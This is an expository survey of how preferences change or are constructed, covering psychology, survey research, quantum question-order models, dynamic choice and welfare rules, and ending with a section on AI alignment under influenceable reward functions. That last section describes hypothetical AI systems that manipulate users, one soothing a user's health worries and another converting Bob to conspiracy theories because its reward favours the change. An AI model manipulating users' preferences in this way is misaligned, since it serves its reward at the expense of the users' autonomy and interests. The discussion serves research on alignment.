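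The model can even explain cyclic preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a shopper with three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each containing a red, a green and a blue ball. She prefers box 1 to box 2 for its red ball, box 2 to box 3 for its green ball and box 3 to box 1 for its blue ball. In each comparison, she finds the balls of the other two colours equally attractive. If she compares two boxes only by the colour that distinguishes them, her preferences between boxes can form a cycle while her view of which balls are prettier stays fixed.

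The model assumes that people's deeper preferences are stable and only their attention changes. An analyst who may choose the properties freely can always make it fit. Suppose each option has a property that no other option has, only the chosen option's property matters in each context, and the person always ranks having such a property above having none. This single, unchanging ranking can explain any pattern of choices, however erratic, in which the person picks one option from each menu in each frame. The fit is then no evidence that preferences are stable, as with Stigler and Becker's fixed tastes.

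We can test the model if we can find out separately which properties matter, perhaps by asking people or tracking what they look at. In related work from 2013, Dietrich and List identify two conditions that preferences must meet. A person must be indifferent between options that share all the properties that matter. And when a new property starts to matter, it must not change how she ranks two options that both lack it.

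For example, if a sunny evening makes Ruth care about being outdoors, she may come to prefer a walk to practising. Her preference between practising and watching videos should stay the same, because she does both indoors. If that preference changed too, and nothing else had started or stopped mattering to her, her new concern with being outdoors could not explain the change, and her ranking of properties would not be fixed.

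## Answers shaped by the question asked

Dietrich and List assume that Ruth's changing choices come from a stable ranking of properties. Many psychologists doubt that people always have such a ranking. They think a person who is asked what she prefers often works out an answer on the spot, from whatever the question brings to mind, and they call the result a constructed preference. If they are right, her answer may not reflect any preference she had before she was asked.

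### Choosing a bet and pricing it

The best-known evidence comes from preference reversals, in which people rank two options one way when they choose between them and the other way when they put a price on each. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, asked people to choose between pairs of bets and later to bid for each bet separately. Lichtenstein and Slovic also interviewed a student who had given these bids:

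| Bet | Outcomes | Average value | His three bids |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11/36 chance of winning 1,600 points, otherwise lose 150 | 385 | 500, 650, 550 |
| B | 35/36 chance of winning 400 points, otherwise lose 100 | 386 | 400, 400, 400 |

He chose B over A all three times, but always bid more for A. The bets are worth almost the same on average, so he could reasonably prefer either one. But if he were willing to trade at his own prices, a dealer could sell him A for 550 points, let him swap it for B, and buy B back for 400.

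Random mistakes would produce some reversals between bets this similar, but people would then choose the riskier bet and bid more for the safer one about as often as they did the opposite. Few people did that. In the first experiment, 127 of the 173 participants bid more for the riskier bet in every pair where they had chosen the safer one. Lichtenstein and Slovic's *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* reports the same pattern among gamblers playing for real money in a Las Vegas casino, even for bets that lose money on average.

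Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people who set a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards. The student would start at 1,600 for A and not come down far enough, but at 400 for B, where little adjustment is needed. People choosing between bets have no such starting point, so the amount they could win matters less. In 1990, Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman found support for this, tracing only about a tenth of reversals to cyclic preferences and most of the rest to people overpricing the riskier bet.

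Slovic (1995), in *The construction of preference*, asked in what sense preferences exist if different ways of eliciting them produce different rankings. A reversal shows that at least one method does not measure a ranking the person already had. It doesn't show that both methods fail, since the student may have preferred B all along and been bad at setting prices.

### No opinion, or a badly measured one?

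Political scientists had a similar dispute about surveys. Philip Converse studied a panel of Americans interviewed in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Many changed sides between interviews on questions such as whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. If people had been gradually changing their minds, their answers should have been less alike after four years than after two, but the correlation was about the same. Converse concluded in 1964 that a minority had fixed opinions on the power and housing question and that the rest answered more or less at random, giving what he called "non-attitudes".

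Christopher Achen replied in 1975 that nearly everyone might have a stable opinion that the survey measured badly. A person who mostly favours private business could answer a vague question differently on two occasions. The table shows how each explanation could account for the same answers from 1,000 people, half of whom agree with a statement in each wave of interviews.

| | Non-attitudes | Measurement error |
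|---|---|---|
| People with a fixed opinion | 360 | 1,000 |
| How they answer | Always according to their opinion | According to their opinion 80% of the time |
| Everyone else | 640 people answer at random | Nobody |
| Same answer in both waves | 360 + 320 = 680 | 640 + 40 = 680 |
| Correlation between waves | 0.36 | 0.36 |

A third wave would not help distinguish the two explanations in this example, because 520 people would give the same answer all three times under either one. After a fourth wave, 440 people would have given the same answer every time under one explanation and 411 under the other.

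Achen used the correlations among three waves to estimate and remove the effect of measurement error, and found that the underlying opinions were very stable. But under his method, a correlation of 0.36 between every pair of waves implies that opinions are perfectly stable and all the instability is error, even if 640 of the 1,000 people have no opinion. His better evidence was that educated and politically interested people answered almost as erratically as everyone else. Non-attitudes should be much rarer among people who follow politics, so he attributed the instability to the questions.

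Researchers could distinguish the explanations more easily by asking ten questions about the same issue in one interview. If the errors are independent, about 360 people would take the same side in all ten answers under Converse's explanation, and about 110 under Achen's. Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder showed in 2008 that opinions look much more stable when researchers average many answers. Both explanations predict this, so the finding alone doesn't show which is correct.

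### What comes to mind

John Zaller proposed a third explanation in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). He argued that most people have many partly conflicting thoughts about an issue, which he called considerations, and that a survey answer depends on which of them they happen to remember. His receive-accept-sample model has three steps:

1. A person receives a political message if she comes across it and understands it. This is more likely if she follows politics.
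2. She accepts the message unless she notices that it conflicts with her values. People who follow politics are also more likely to notice this. If she accepts it, it becomes one of her considerations.
3. When an interviewer asks her a question, she samples the considerations that come to mind most easily, often because she has thought about them recently, and answers according to their balance.

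The first two steps work in opposite directions. Suppose a message conflicts with the values of everyone in the table.

| Attention to politics | Receives it | Accepts it if received | Receives and accepts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 90% | 18% |
| Medium | 60% | 60% | 36% |
| High | 90% | 10% | 9% |

The message most influences people who pay moderate attention, because they are likely to hear it but don't know enough to resist it.

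The third step explains why answers are unstable. Suppose Ruth has ten considerations about a proposed concert hall, six in favour and four against. She thinks of three at random and answers with the majority. She supports the hall two-thirds of the time, and has a 44 per cent chance of giving different answers in two separate interviews. If the interviewer has just asked about local taxes, so that one of the three is certain to be against the hall, her chance of supporting it falls to 42 per cent.

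*Evolutionary Processes in Quantum Decision Theory* describes a question-order effect in a December 2008 poll. Of the people who had just said whether they approved of President George W. Bush's performance, 88 per cent were dissatisfied with the state of the country, compared with 78 per cent of those who had not.

Zaller did not think Ruth has one true attitude for the survey to measure. Achen could reply that Ruth's balance of six to four is an opinion, and that sampling is just another source of error. This reply works if the errors average out, but here they depend on the earlier questions. An interview that opens with taxes and one that opens with music would give different averages, and somebody would have to decide which average measures Ruth's opinion.

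To test the model, Zaller and Stanley Feldman asked people what had come to mind as they answered. Those who mentioned considerations on both sides changed their answers more often between interviews, as the model predicts. However, people may make up reasons for an answer they reached some other way. In the rival "online" model of Milton Lodge and his colleagues, a person updates an overall impression whenever she learns something and then forgets the details. She would have an attitude before anyone asked, even if she could not explain it.

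### A preference that builds up over seconds

Decision field theory, which Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend published in 1993, describes construction within a single decision. A person's attention moves between the attributes of her options. At each moment, the options that do well on the attribute she is considering gain support and the others lose it. Each option has a running preference state, which changes according to

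new state = k × old state + current gain or loss.

The number k determines how much of her earlier impressions she keeps. She chooses the first option whose state reaches a threshold. In the full theory, options also suppress each other, more strongly when they are similar.

Suppose k is 1 and Ruth is deciding between practising and watching videos. At 60 per cent of moments she thinks about improving her playing, which moves her one step towards practising. At the rest she thinks about fun, which moves her one step towards the videos. She decides once either option is ahead by a set number of steps. The table gives the chance that she practises.

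| Steps needed | Starts neutral | Starts one step towards videos |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (in a hurry) | 69% | 42% |
| 5 (has time) | 88% | 82% |

If a clip is already playing and she is in a hurry, she will usually watch videos. With more time, she will usually practise, even though she values the attributes in the same way and her attention follows the same pattern.

The theory therefore predicts how long decisions take as well as what people choose. It can also produce the decoy effect. The options need time to suppress each other, so decoys should matter less when people are hurried, as experiments have found.

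In 2005, Joseph Johnson and Busemeyer extended the theory to prices. In their model, a person compares a bet with a trial price and moves the price up or down until the two seem equally good. If she starts in the middle of each bet's range of outcomes, her first trial price is 725 for bet A and 150 for bet B. Stopping early would make her price for A too high and her price for B too low. The student's bids for A fit this account, but his bids of 400 for B fit Lichtenstein and Slovic's better, since 400 was the amount he could win.

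In this theory, Ruth constructs her preference state from the values she puts on improvement and fun, and from the chance that she thinks about each. These already exist before anyone offers her a choice, so an observer who knew them could predict how her choices would vary with time pressure.

### When the first answer changes the second

Other psychologists have modelled the effect of question order with the mathematics of quantum theory. In a Gallup poll of September 1997, half of the 1,002 respondents said whether Bill Clinton was honest and trustworthy and then answered the same question about his vice-president, Al Gore. The other half answered about Gore first. Among people who gave a yes-or-no answer, these percentages said yes:

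| | Asked first | Asked second |
|---|---|---|
| Clinton | 53% | 59% |
| Gore | 76% | 67% |

In *A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests*, Wang and Busemeyer (2013) use the mathematics of quantum theory because it was designed for measurements whose order matters. They make no claim about quantum physics in the brain, and Busemeyer and Wang (2015) write that their research is not concerned with whether the brain is a quantum computer.

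The simplest version represents a person's state of mind as an arrow on a flat sheet and each possible answer as a line on the same sheet. The "yes" and "no" lines for any one question are at right angles. The probability of an answer is the squared cosine of the angle between the arrow and that answer's line. After she answers, the arrow moves onto the line she chose, and its new position determines the probabilities for the next question.

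In Wang and Busemeyer's example, the "yes" lines for Clinton and Gore are 45 degrees apart, and the arrow lies between them, about 33 degrees from Clinton's and 12 from Gore's. The probability that the respondent says yes to the first question is 70 per cent if it is about Clinton and 96 per cent if it is about Gore. Either answer moves the arrow to a line 45 degrees from both the "yes" and "no" lines for the other politician, so the probability of a yes to the second question is 50 per cent. The gap between the politicians disappears in the second question, an exaggerated version of what happened in the poll.

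Before the first question, this person has a tendency towards each answer rather than a hidden yes or no for the interviewer to discover. Answering replaces these tendencies with a definite state.

The model makes a prediction that does not depend on the angles. For any two yes-or-no questions A and B,

p(Ay, Bn) + p(An, By) = p(By, An) + p(Bn, Ay),

where p(Ay, Bn) is the probability of saying yes to A and then no to B. This is the quantum question equality, or QQ equality. It means that the share of people who give different answers to the two questions is the same in both orders. In the simple version, the chance that the second answer differs from the first depends only on the angle between the two "yes" lines, which is the same whichever question comes first. *Quantum-like Cognition in Process Theories* (2026) notes that the equality holds for every model of this projective kind, in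 which answering projects the arrow onto the part of the space that represents the answer.

In the Clinton–Gore poll, 22.1 per cent of people answered the two questions differently when Clinton came first, and 22.5 per cent did when Gore came first. Wang, Solloway and colleagues tested the equality on 70 national surveys of 651 to 3,006 people each and found strong support for it in *Context Effects Produced by Question Orders Reveal Quantum Nature of Human Judgments* (2014). If changing the order makes "yes to A, no to B" more common, the equality requires "no to A, yes to B" to become less common by the same amount. Busemeyer and Wang report a correlation of −0.82 between the two changes across the 70 surveys. Sampling error would keep the correlation from reaching −1 even if the equality were exactly true.

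One earlier Gallup poll clearly violated the equality. It asked whether the baseball players Pete Rose and Joe Jackson should be eligible for the Hall of Fame. When Rose came first, 34 per cent of people gave different answers about the two players, compared with 19 per cent when Jackson came first. Wang and Busemeyer point out that the interviewers described each player's offence before asking about him, whereas the model assumes that only the first answer changes the state before the second question. *Beyond-Quantum Modeling of Question Order Effects and Response Replicability in Psychological Measurements* (2015) objects that each description could be counted as part of the question, and then the equality should still hold.

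### Can ordinary probability do the same?

The simplest quantum model fails even on the Clinton–Gore poll. It represents each answer as a single line, so the chance of a yes to Gore after a yes to Clinton must equal the chance of a yes to Clinton after a yes to Gore. In the poll, these chances were 92 and 74 per cent. Boyer-Kassem, Duchêne and Guerci (2015), in *Testing quantum-like models of judgment for question order effect*, derived a set of such conditions and found that most of the existing data violated them. Models that represent an answer with more than one dimension avoid these conditions, but are harder to test.

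The QQ equality doesn't require quantum mathematics either. Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, proves that a simple classical model satisfies it exactly. With probability r, a person repeats her first answer. Otherwise, she answers the second question as she would have if it had come first. The chance of two different answers is then

(1 − r) × [p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q],

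where p and q are the chances of a yes to each question when it comes first. Swapping p and q leaves this unchanged, so the order makes no difference.

This model fits the equality but not the order effects. To match the Clinton–Gore disagreement rate, r has to be about 0.54. Clinton should then gain 12 points from coming second and Gore should lose 12, but the actual changes were 5 and 9. The model fits a 1996 poll about racial hostility even worse. That poll asked how many white people dislike black people, and how many black people dislike white people. Coming second raised the share answering "many" or "almost all" by 12 points for one question and 10 for the other, but under the repetition model, one share must fall by as much as the other rises. Kang also cites Wang and colleagues' analysis of a repeat-choice model constrained to satisfy the equality. The order effects predicted by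 that model had a correlation of only 0.04 with the real ones.

More flexible classical models may do better. *Classic-Probability Accounts Of Mirrored (Quantum-Like) Order Effects In Human Judgments* proposes a class of repeat-choice models in response to Wang and colleagues' challenge. In *Mathematical invariants in people's probabilistic reasoning*, Costello and Watts (2017) suggest that people estimate probabilities by counting examples in memory, with some random miscounting. They extend this account to question order by letting the first question affect which memories a person samples, much as in Zaller's model.

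Their evidence against the quantum model comes from a different task, in which people estimated the probabilities of events. If we add a person's estimates for "A and B" and "A and not B" and subtract her estimate for A, the result should be zero. The same holds with A and B swapped. The quantum model predicts that at least one of the two results will be zero, but the averages were 0.26 and 0.23. Random miscounting would make both averages positive and equal, because two of the three estimates are added and only one is subtracted, so the errors don't cancel. The implications for political opinions are less clear, because those are not probability estimates.

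A further test is to ask question A, then B, then A again. We would expect most people to repeat their first answer. But in the 45-degree example, someone who has said yes to Clinton and then answered about Gore has only an even chance of saying yes to Clinton again. *Quantum Models for Psychological Measurements* (Khrennikov, Basieva and colleagues, 2014) showed that standard quantum models can't combine order effects with reliably repeated answers. Busemeyer, a co-author, later worked with Wang to test the quantum prediction that answering B makes the second answer to A less certain. Their paper, *Is there a problem with quantum models of psychological measurements?* (2017), reports that results from 325 participants and 12 sets of issues support the prediction.

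*Application of Theory of Quantum Instruments to Psychology* (Ozawa and Khrennikov, 2019) develops a more general quantum model that allows both order effects and repeated answers. Kang notes that this model can also satisfy the QQ equality, but that general models of this type don't have to. Such models therefore don't make the prediction that provided the best evidence for the quantum approach.

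## Judging a choice when a person's preferences disagree

The models so far describe how Ruth's preferences can conflict, but most of them leave open which ones she should act on. She needs an answer whenever she makes a plan that she may later want to abandon. Anyone who wants to help her also needs one when she wants different things at different times.

### The potential addict

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* describes a type of problem in which each choice in a series seems to serve a person's concerns but the series as a whole does not. Peter Hammond's 1976 example is a potential addict. She first decides whether to try a drug. If she tries it, her tastes change, and she then decides whether to stop or continue. These utilities fit the story:

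| Outcome | Her ranking before trying | Her ranking after trying |
|---|---|---|
| Never try | 2 | 0 |
| Try, then stop | 3 | 1 |
| Try, then continue | 0 | 2 |

If she is naive, she plans to try the drug and then stop. But once she has tried it, she prefers to continue, so she ends up with the outcome she originally ranked worst.

If she follows Strotz's consistent planning, she reasons backwards, treating her future tastes as a fact to plan around. She knows that she would continue, so she compares 0 with 2 and never tries the drug. The rule's main attraction is that it never relies on her doing something she won't want to do when the time comes.

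Edward McClennen argued in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) that she could do better through resolute choice, which means adopting the plan to try the drug and stop, and then stopping because that was the plan. She ranks this outcome above never trying the drug both before (3 against 2) and after (1 against 0), so consistent planning, which leads her never to try it, gives her an outcome she likes less at both times.

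But when the time comes to stop, she would rather continue. If being rational means choosing what you now prefer from the options you still have, her old plan gives her no reason to stop. Michael Bratman's work on intentions suggests a partial reply. Someone who reconsidered every plan whenever her preferences shifted could never finish a degree, so she benefits from a general habit of sticking to plans. But even with this habit, she may give in to a craving. If she stops as planned with probability q, the resolute plan is worth 3q on average by her original ranking, which is better than never trying only if q is above two-thirds.

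Changing tastes do not always create this problem. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* (Selden and Wei, 2015) gives conditions under which naive and sophisticated people make the same plan and never revise it.

Most people would side with the potential addict's earlier ranking, but probably because of what they think about drugs. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2018) describes Fernando, who can sign an irrevocable agreement to give 10 per cent of his pension to charity. He wants to sign, but knows that when he retires he will prefer to give the money to his children. Like the potential addict, he can bind a later self who will disagree, but it's much less obvious that he should.

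### Averaging the selves

Pettigrew proposes that a person treat herself as a collective of selves with different values, and choose the option with the highest weighted average of their utilities. She should still use her present beliefs about what will happen, because these already take her past evidence into account.

Pettigrew's main example is Aneri, who must choose between training as a police officer and working as a conservation officer. She would find police work frustrating now because it leaves little room for self-direction, but she expects the job to make her value conformity more. The table uses his utilities, with weights of 0.1 for her past self, 0.6 for her present self and 0.3 for the future self who will have the job.

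| Job | Past self | Present self | Future self in that job | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police | 3 | 3 | 10 | 5.1 |
| Conservation | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.0 |

Aneri should therefore join the police, but only just. If her future self's weight were below two-sevenths, or about 0.29, she should choose conservation.

Averaging can also give an answer where simpler rules fail. Another of Pettigrew's characters, Cheragh, is deciding whether to write a novel. Writing it would raise her literary standards so much that she would wish she hadn't written it, but if she doesn't write it, she will wish she had. She therefore can't follow the rule of doing whatever she will later be glad she did. Suppose writing the novel is worth 8 by her present standards and 2 by the higher ones, and not writing it is worth 5 by both. If we ignore her past self, she should write it if her future self's weight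 in the average is below one half.

Like the model of chosen worldviews, this method requires utilities that are comparable between selves. The usual way to measure a person's utility for an outcome is to find a gamble between her best and worst outcomes that she likes as much as that outcome. But the analyst can choose any two numbers for the best and worst outcomes. If we subtract 3 from all of the future police officer's utilities, her preferences stay the same, but the average for police work falls to 4.2 and Aneri should choose conservation.

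We could give every self's worst outcome a utility of 0 and its best a utility of 1. Pettigrew objects that someone who imagined a new and more horrible form of torture would get more utility from lemon ice cream. Alternatively, we could look for two outcomes that the person likes as much after the change as before. Joining the police probably won't change how much Aneri likes chocolate ice cream or lemon sorbet. If she likes one more than the other, keeping each one's utility constant over time fixes the whole scale. However, this would hide a change that made everything matter more to her, or less.

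Another problem is that the weights may depend on which self the choice creates. Pettigrew, following the philosopher Derek Parfit, thinks a self can deserve more weight if it is more closely connected to the present one, for instance by shared memories and values. The future police officer shares fewer of Aneri's present values than the future conservation officer would. If we therefore reduce the police officer's weight from 0.3 to 0.2 and give the difference to Aneri's present self, the average for police work falls to 4.4. This approach favours Aneri staying as she is, because it gives a future self less weight the more the choice would change her.

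Such weights can even favor an option that all her selves rank lower. Suppose Aneri now rates a job at home 3 and a job abroad 4, and would later rate them 10 and 11, whichever she takes. She always prefers the job abroad. But if moving away would weaken her connection to her future self, so that this self has a weight of 0.1 instead of 0.5, the job abroad has a weighted average of 4.7 and the job at home 6.5.

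### Experiences that nobody can value in advance

L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) raises a more basic doubt about whether someone in Aneri's position could know that her future utility would be 10. Paul discusses experiences that change people's core preferences and that people can't understand without having them. Her best-known example is becoming a parent. People normally judge an outcome by imagining themselves in it, but Paul argues that a childless person can't accurately imagine being a parent. That person therefore has no utility for parenthood to put into the calculation.

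Pettigrew replies that a person deciding whether to have a child can treat her utility as uncertain. Suppose that, among parents who used to be like her, 40 per cent value having a child at 2 and the rest value it at 4. The expected value is 3.2, so she should have a child if she values remaining childless at 3. Paul answers that such averages are too coarse to show how this person would experience parenthood. Paul also thinks an authentic choice must draw on the person's own imagination or experience.

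The unknown part of a choice may also be too small to change the decision. *Preference Change* (Strohmaier and Messerli, 2023) discusses a model by Kevin Reuter and Messerli in which a person gives each consideration a weight. Suppose her partner's wishes have a weight of 0.40, money 0.35 and the experience itself 0.25. If her partner wants a child and money favours neither option, having a child scores at least 0.575 and not having one at most 0.425, whatever the experience is like. Reuter and Messerli found that people's weights often allow them to decide without knowing what the experience is like. Paul and two colleagues responded that people may give the experience a low weight just because it is hard to evaluate.

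Paul's solution is to ask whether you want to discover what the new life is like. Strohmaier and Messerli point out that you can answer this without imagining that life, even though Paul thought an authentic choice required imagining it. They also cite evidence that people predict their happiness about equally badly whether or not an experience is transformative. This suggests that choosing parenthood is less unusual than Paul claims, but it doesn't settle how anyone should choose between their current values and the ones they would acquire.

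### A rule that never overrules a choice

Someone judging on Ruth's behalf has even less access to her future experience, but can observe her choices. Bernheim argues that attempts to infer or measure a person's well-being run into serious conceptual difficulties, and prefers to define welfare directly by choice. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, which became a journal article in 2009, propose a rule for people whose choices conflict:

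x is better than y for a person if she never chooses y when x is available.

"Never" covers every menu, frame and date that the analyst considers relevant. Like Salant and Rubinstein, Bernheim and Rangel separate the options from the conditions under which a person chooses, such as the order of a list or the time of the decision. Hunger, however, changes what eating is like, so it belongs in the description of the outcome.

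The rule can't produce a cycle, however erratic the person's choices are. Suppose it ranked practising above a walk, a walk above videos, and videos above practising. If Ruth were offered all three, any choice she made would contradict the ranking, because an option ranked higher would be available. The rule also never overrules her, because it never ranks another option on a menu above one she chose from it. Bernheim and Rangel prove that every other rule that never overrules her makes fewer comparisons.

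But the rule doesn't rank options when a person's choices between them conflict. Suppose we observe Ruth choosing between practising (p), videos (v) and tidying (t) in one frame after another, and her choices in each frame follow the ranking shown.

| Frame added | Her ranking in that frame | Comparisons the rule still makes |
|---|---|---|
| Diary open | p ≻ v ≻ t | p over v, p over t, v over t |
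| Phone in hand | v ≻ p ≻ t | p over t, v over t |
| Practising listed last | v ≻ t ≻ p | v over t |
| Advert for storage boxes | t ≻ p ≻ v | None |

Adding a frame can remove comparisons but never create one. After four frames, the rule can't criticise anything Ruth does.

Present bias can have the same effect with only one person and two rewards. Suppose Ruth's β is 0.95 per day, her δ is 1, and she can have 1 unit of utility today or a larger amount in a year. By Bernheim and Rangel's theorem, waiting is better only if the later amount exceeds about 135 million units, and not waiting is better only if it is below about 1.05 units. The rule does not rank the two options for any amount in between.

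For example, a reward might start at 1 unit and grow by 5 per cent each day until Ruth takes it. If she is sophisticated, she knows that if she waits, she will take it tomorrow, and tomorrow's 1.05 feels like just under 1 today. She therefore takes the 1 immediately, although waiting a year would have brought her 54 million. Because she chose 1 when 54 million was available, the rule can't rank the 54 million higher. Bernheim and Rangel accept that with a bias like this, the rule may help with short-term procrastination but not with retirement planning.

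### Deleting suspect choices

The analyst can recover some comparisons by excluding choices that seem unreliable. Bernheim and Rangel give the example of American visitors to Britain who look left before stepping into the road and are hit by traffic from the right. The visitors knew which way the traffic came but were not paying attention, so their choice to step out doesn't show that they wanted to be hit. We can exclude it and rely on choices they made while paying attention to the traffic.

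Excluding choices made under a misunderstanding is fairly uncontroversial, but it doesn't settle many of the conflicts in this report. Ruth may understand her options equally well in the morning and the evening. Practising ranks above videos if we keep only the choices she makes with her diary open, and below them if we keep only those she makes with her phone in hand. Either way we get a complete ranking, but it depends on which choices the analyst decided to keep.

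We might ask Ruth to say which of her choices should count. Bernheim and Rangel point out that her answer is another choice, which she also makes at some time and in some frame. If it conflicts with her other choices, we face the same regress as with second-order preferences.

Economists who study present bias often avoid the problem by using the long-run criterion, which means ignoring β and judging a plan by δ alone. The best argument for it is that Ruth agrees with it at every date except the one when the burden or temptation is immediate. Bernheim and Rangel reach a similar result by counting only choices in which a person commits to a whole plan at once. The best plan is then the one she prefers at the first date. If that date comes before any of the plan's burdens or benefits arrive, the same plan is best under the long-run criterion.

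Counting dates is a weak argument, however. Ruth may have many days to think about a temptation in advance, but most of the choices she actually makes may be between something now and something later. It is also unclear that she sees the options better from a distance. In 1984 Jay Christensen-Szalanski reported that women who had wanted to avoid anaesthesia during childbirth tended to want it during active labour, and again preferred to avoid it a month after the birth. The long-run criterion would favour the preference they held before and after labour, although they were in pain only when they held the other one.

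### What she would want if she knew more

Informed-preference accounts judge a choice by what the person would prefer with better information and clearer thinking. In a version John Harsanyi defended in 1977, a person's true preferences are those she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest care and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. On this view, a thirsty person who reaches for a glass of poison, believing it is water, does not truly prefer the poison. The account also lets an analyst criticize choices that a person makes consistently, which Bernheim and Rangel's rule does not if the analyst counts all of that person's choices as evidence.

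What a person would want for herself if she were fully informed may be a poor guide to what she should choose now, because the informed person may have different needs. If Ruth already knew everything about playing the cello, she would not want lessons, but the real Ruth needs them. In 1986, Peter Railton proposed asking instead what the informed person would want the real one to want. The informed Ruth would want the real Ruth to want lessons, even though she doesn't need them herself.

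This still assumes that one person could understand every life open to her. Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that no one could, because each life would change how a person saw the others. Ruth might find teaching dull if she first learned what it is like to be a touring soloist, but find touring lonely if she first learned what it is like to teach. Full information may therefore not lead her to a single preference, and an analyst who chose the order in which she learned could influence the result. Information helps most when a person is wrong about how to get what she wants, and less when learning more would change what she wants.

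### When contentment is suspect

Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) examines people who have no conflict to resolve because they have stopped wanting what they can't have. In the fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. If welfare means getting what you want, the fox loses nothing by being kept from the grapes. Elster called preferences adaptive when they change as the fox's does, unintentionally and only because something is out of reach. He distinguished this from a deliberate attempt to change one's desires, such as a Stoic might make.

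Von Weizsäcker also used the word "adaptive" for tastes that favour whatever a person is used to, and welcomed them because they yield one long-run ranking. Elster's example shows that such a ranking may leave out how a preference came about. If an orchestra rejects Ruth and she then loses interest in it, she may turn down every later invitation. Her choices would be consistent, so she would count as better off outside the orchestra under Bernheim and Rangel's rule. The rule therefore gives a clearer verdict about people who have resigned themselves to a situation than about people who are still torn.

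Amartya Sen made a related point about reports of well-being, citing a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. In the survey, 48.5 per cent of widowers but only 2.5 per cent of widows said they were ill or in indifferent health. Widows were a particularly deprived group, so they were probably not healthier than the widowers. But the survey can't show whether they had stopped wanting better health, had never learned to expect it, or did not feel entitled to complain.

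Adapting can also be good for people. If an injury ended Ruth's playing and she came to love singing, few would call her new preference suspect, even if she had not planned the change. It would also be odd to lower dialysis patients' ratings of their own lives because they have adapted. The origin of a preference is a reason to investigate it, but we can't infer from it what the person would want otherwise. An observer could give Ruth another chance to join the orchestra and see whether she takes it. If she does, she had probably been resigned to staying out, but if she doesn't, she may have found something better or may just be used to staying away.

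People can also produce contentment in others by steering their choices. A nudge changes how a choice is presented in order to influence it, and one test of a nudge is whether the people it influences consider it legitimate. Pettigrew discusses an objection by L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein that this test often goes wrong when the choice changes a person's values. If a recruiter nudged Aneri into the police, she might approve afterwards only because the job had made her more conformist. Pettigrew instead applies his method of averaging, so her later approval counts but does not decide the matter alone. With a weight of 0.3 on her future self as a police officer, the nudge would narrowly benefit Aneri, and with a weight of 0.2 it would harm her. Because the result depends on the weight, the recruiter, who wants her to join, should not set it.

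## An AI that can change the preferences it serves

A recruiter might nudge Aneri once, but an AI assistant can influence the same person every day, and its developers may train it on her reactions. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, but later tells it to forget this and order fast food. Suppose the developers trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well. Alice would end up content with an outcome that would have horrified her at the start.

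### From one reward function to several

Computer scientists usually describe a series of decisions as a Markov decision process, or MDP. Suppose an app suggests an activity to Ruth every hour of the evening. The state is everything about the situation that matters, such as the time and whether her cello is out of its case. The actions are the app's possible suggestions. A transition rule gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and the action, and a reward function R scores each step. A policy π specifies the app's action in each state. The best policy has the highest expected total reward over a fixed number of steps, called the horizon.

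In the usual approach to alignment, developers estimate R from what people say or choose, then train a system to maximise it. This approach treats R as fixed, so it keeps the standard theory's assumption of a single stable ranking.

Carroll and colleagues' Dynamic Reward MDP (DR-MDP) adds a preference state θ. The transition rule now gives both the next θ and the next state of the world, and both can depend on the AI's action. For example, if the app plays clips all evening, Ruth may come to find practising dull. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, which can score any step, including steps in which the person has a different θ. The reward function for Ruth's morning preferences can therefore be used to score a clip that she will enjoy in the evening.

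The new difficulty is choosing how to score a history. Even if we treat θ as part of the state and keep a single reward function, someone has to decide whether that function scores the evening's clip by her morning or her evening preferences. Carroll and colleagues prove that once we have decided how to score a whole history, an ordinary MDP can represent the problem. It only needs to store the history in its state and give the full score as a reward at the end.

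### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In their main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing him the theories turns him into a conspiracy theorist. Doing nothing leaves him unconverted, or turns him back if he has already converted. The original Bob scores a step at −100 if the system shows him the theories and 10 if it does nothing. The converted Bob scores the same steps at 100 and −100. The table gives the totals if Bob starts out unconverted.

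| Who scores each step | Always show, 2 steps | Do nothing, 2 steps | Always show, 3 steps | Do nothing, 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original Bob | −200 | 20 | −300 | 30 |
| The converted Bob | 200 | −200 | 300 | −300 |
| Bob as he is at that step | 0 | 20 | 100 | 30 |

The best policy differs between the first two rows. Carroll and colleagues call a DR-MDP normatively ambiguous if no policy is best according to every preference state the person could reach.

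The last row adds up Bob's momentary scores. Over two steps, converting him loses 100 and then gains 100, so doing nothing is better by 20. Over three steps, converting him is better by 70, and each further step adds 90 to that lead. Two tables in the paper's appendix imply that converting him becomes better sooner, but the scores used here match the main text, where the switch happens at three steps.

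To say that the system influenced Bob, we need to know how his preferences would have changed without it. Carroll and colleagues say that a policy influences him if his preferences evolve differently under it than under an inaction policy, which always does nothing. A scoring rule creates an incentive for influence if every policy that scores best under it influences him. This definition includes influence that is only a side effect. If developers rewarded a system only for making suggestions at random, and those suggestions changed Ruth's tastes, they would have created an incentive for influence even though the system gained nothing from the change.

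Adding up momentary scores can even favour a plan that every self rejects. In another of the paper's examples, a person originally scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0. Once influenced, she scores them at 25 and 20, so she prefers inaction in both states. Over two steps, inaction totals 10, while influencing her and then stopping totals 25, with 0 from her original self and 25 from her influenced self. Yet both selves prefer inaction throughout, since her original self scores it at 10 and the other plan at 5, and her influenced self scores them at 50 and 45.

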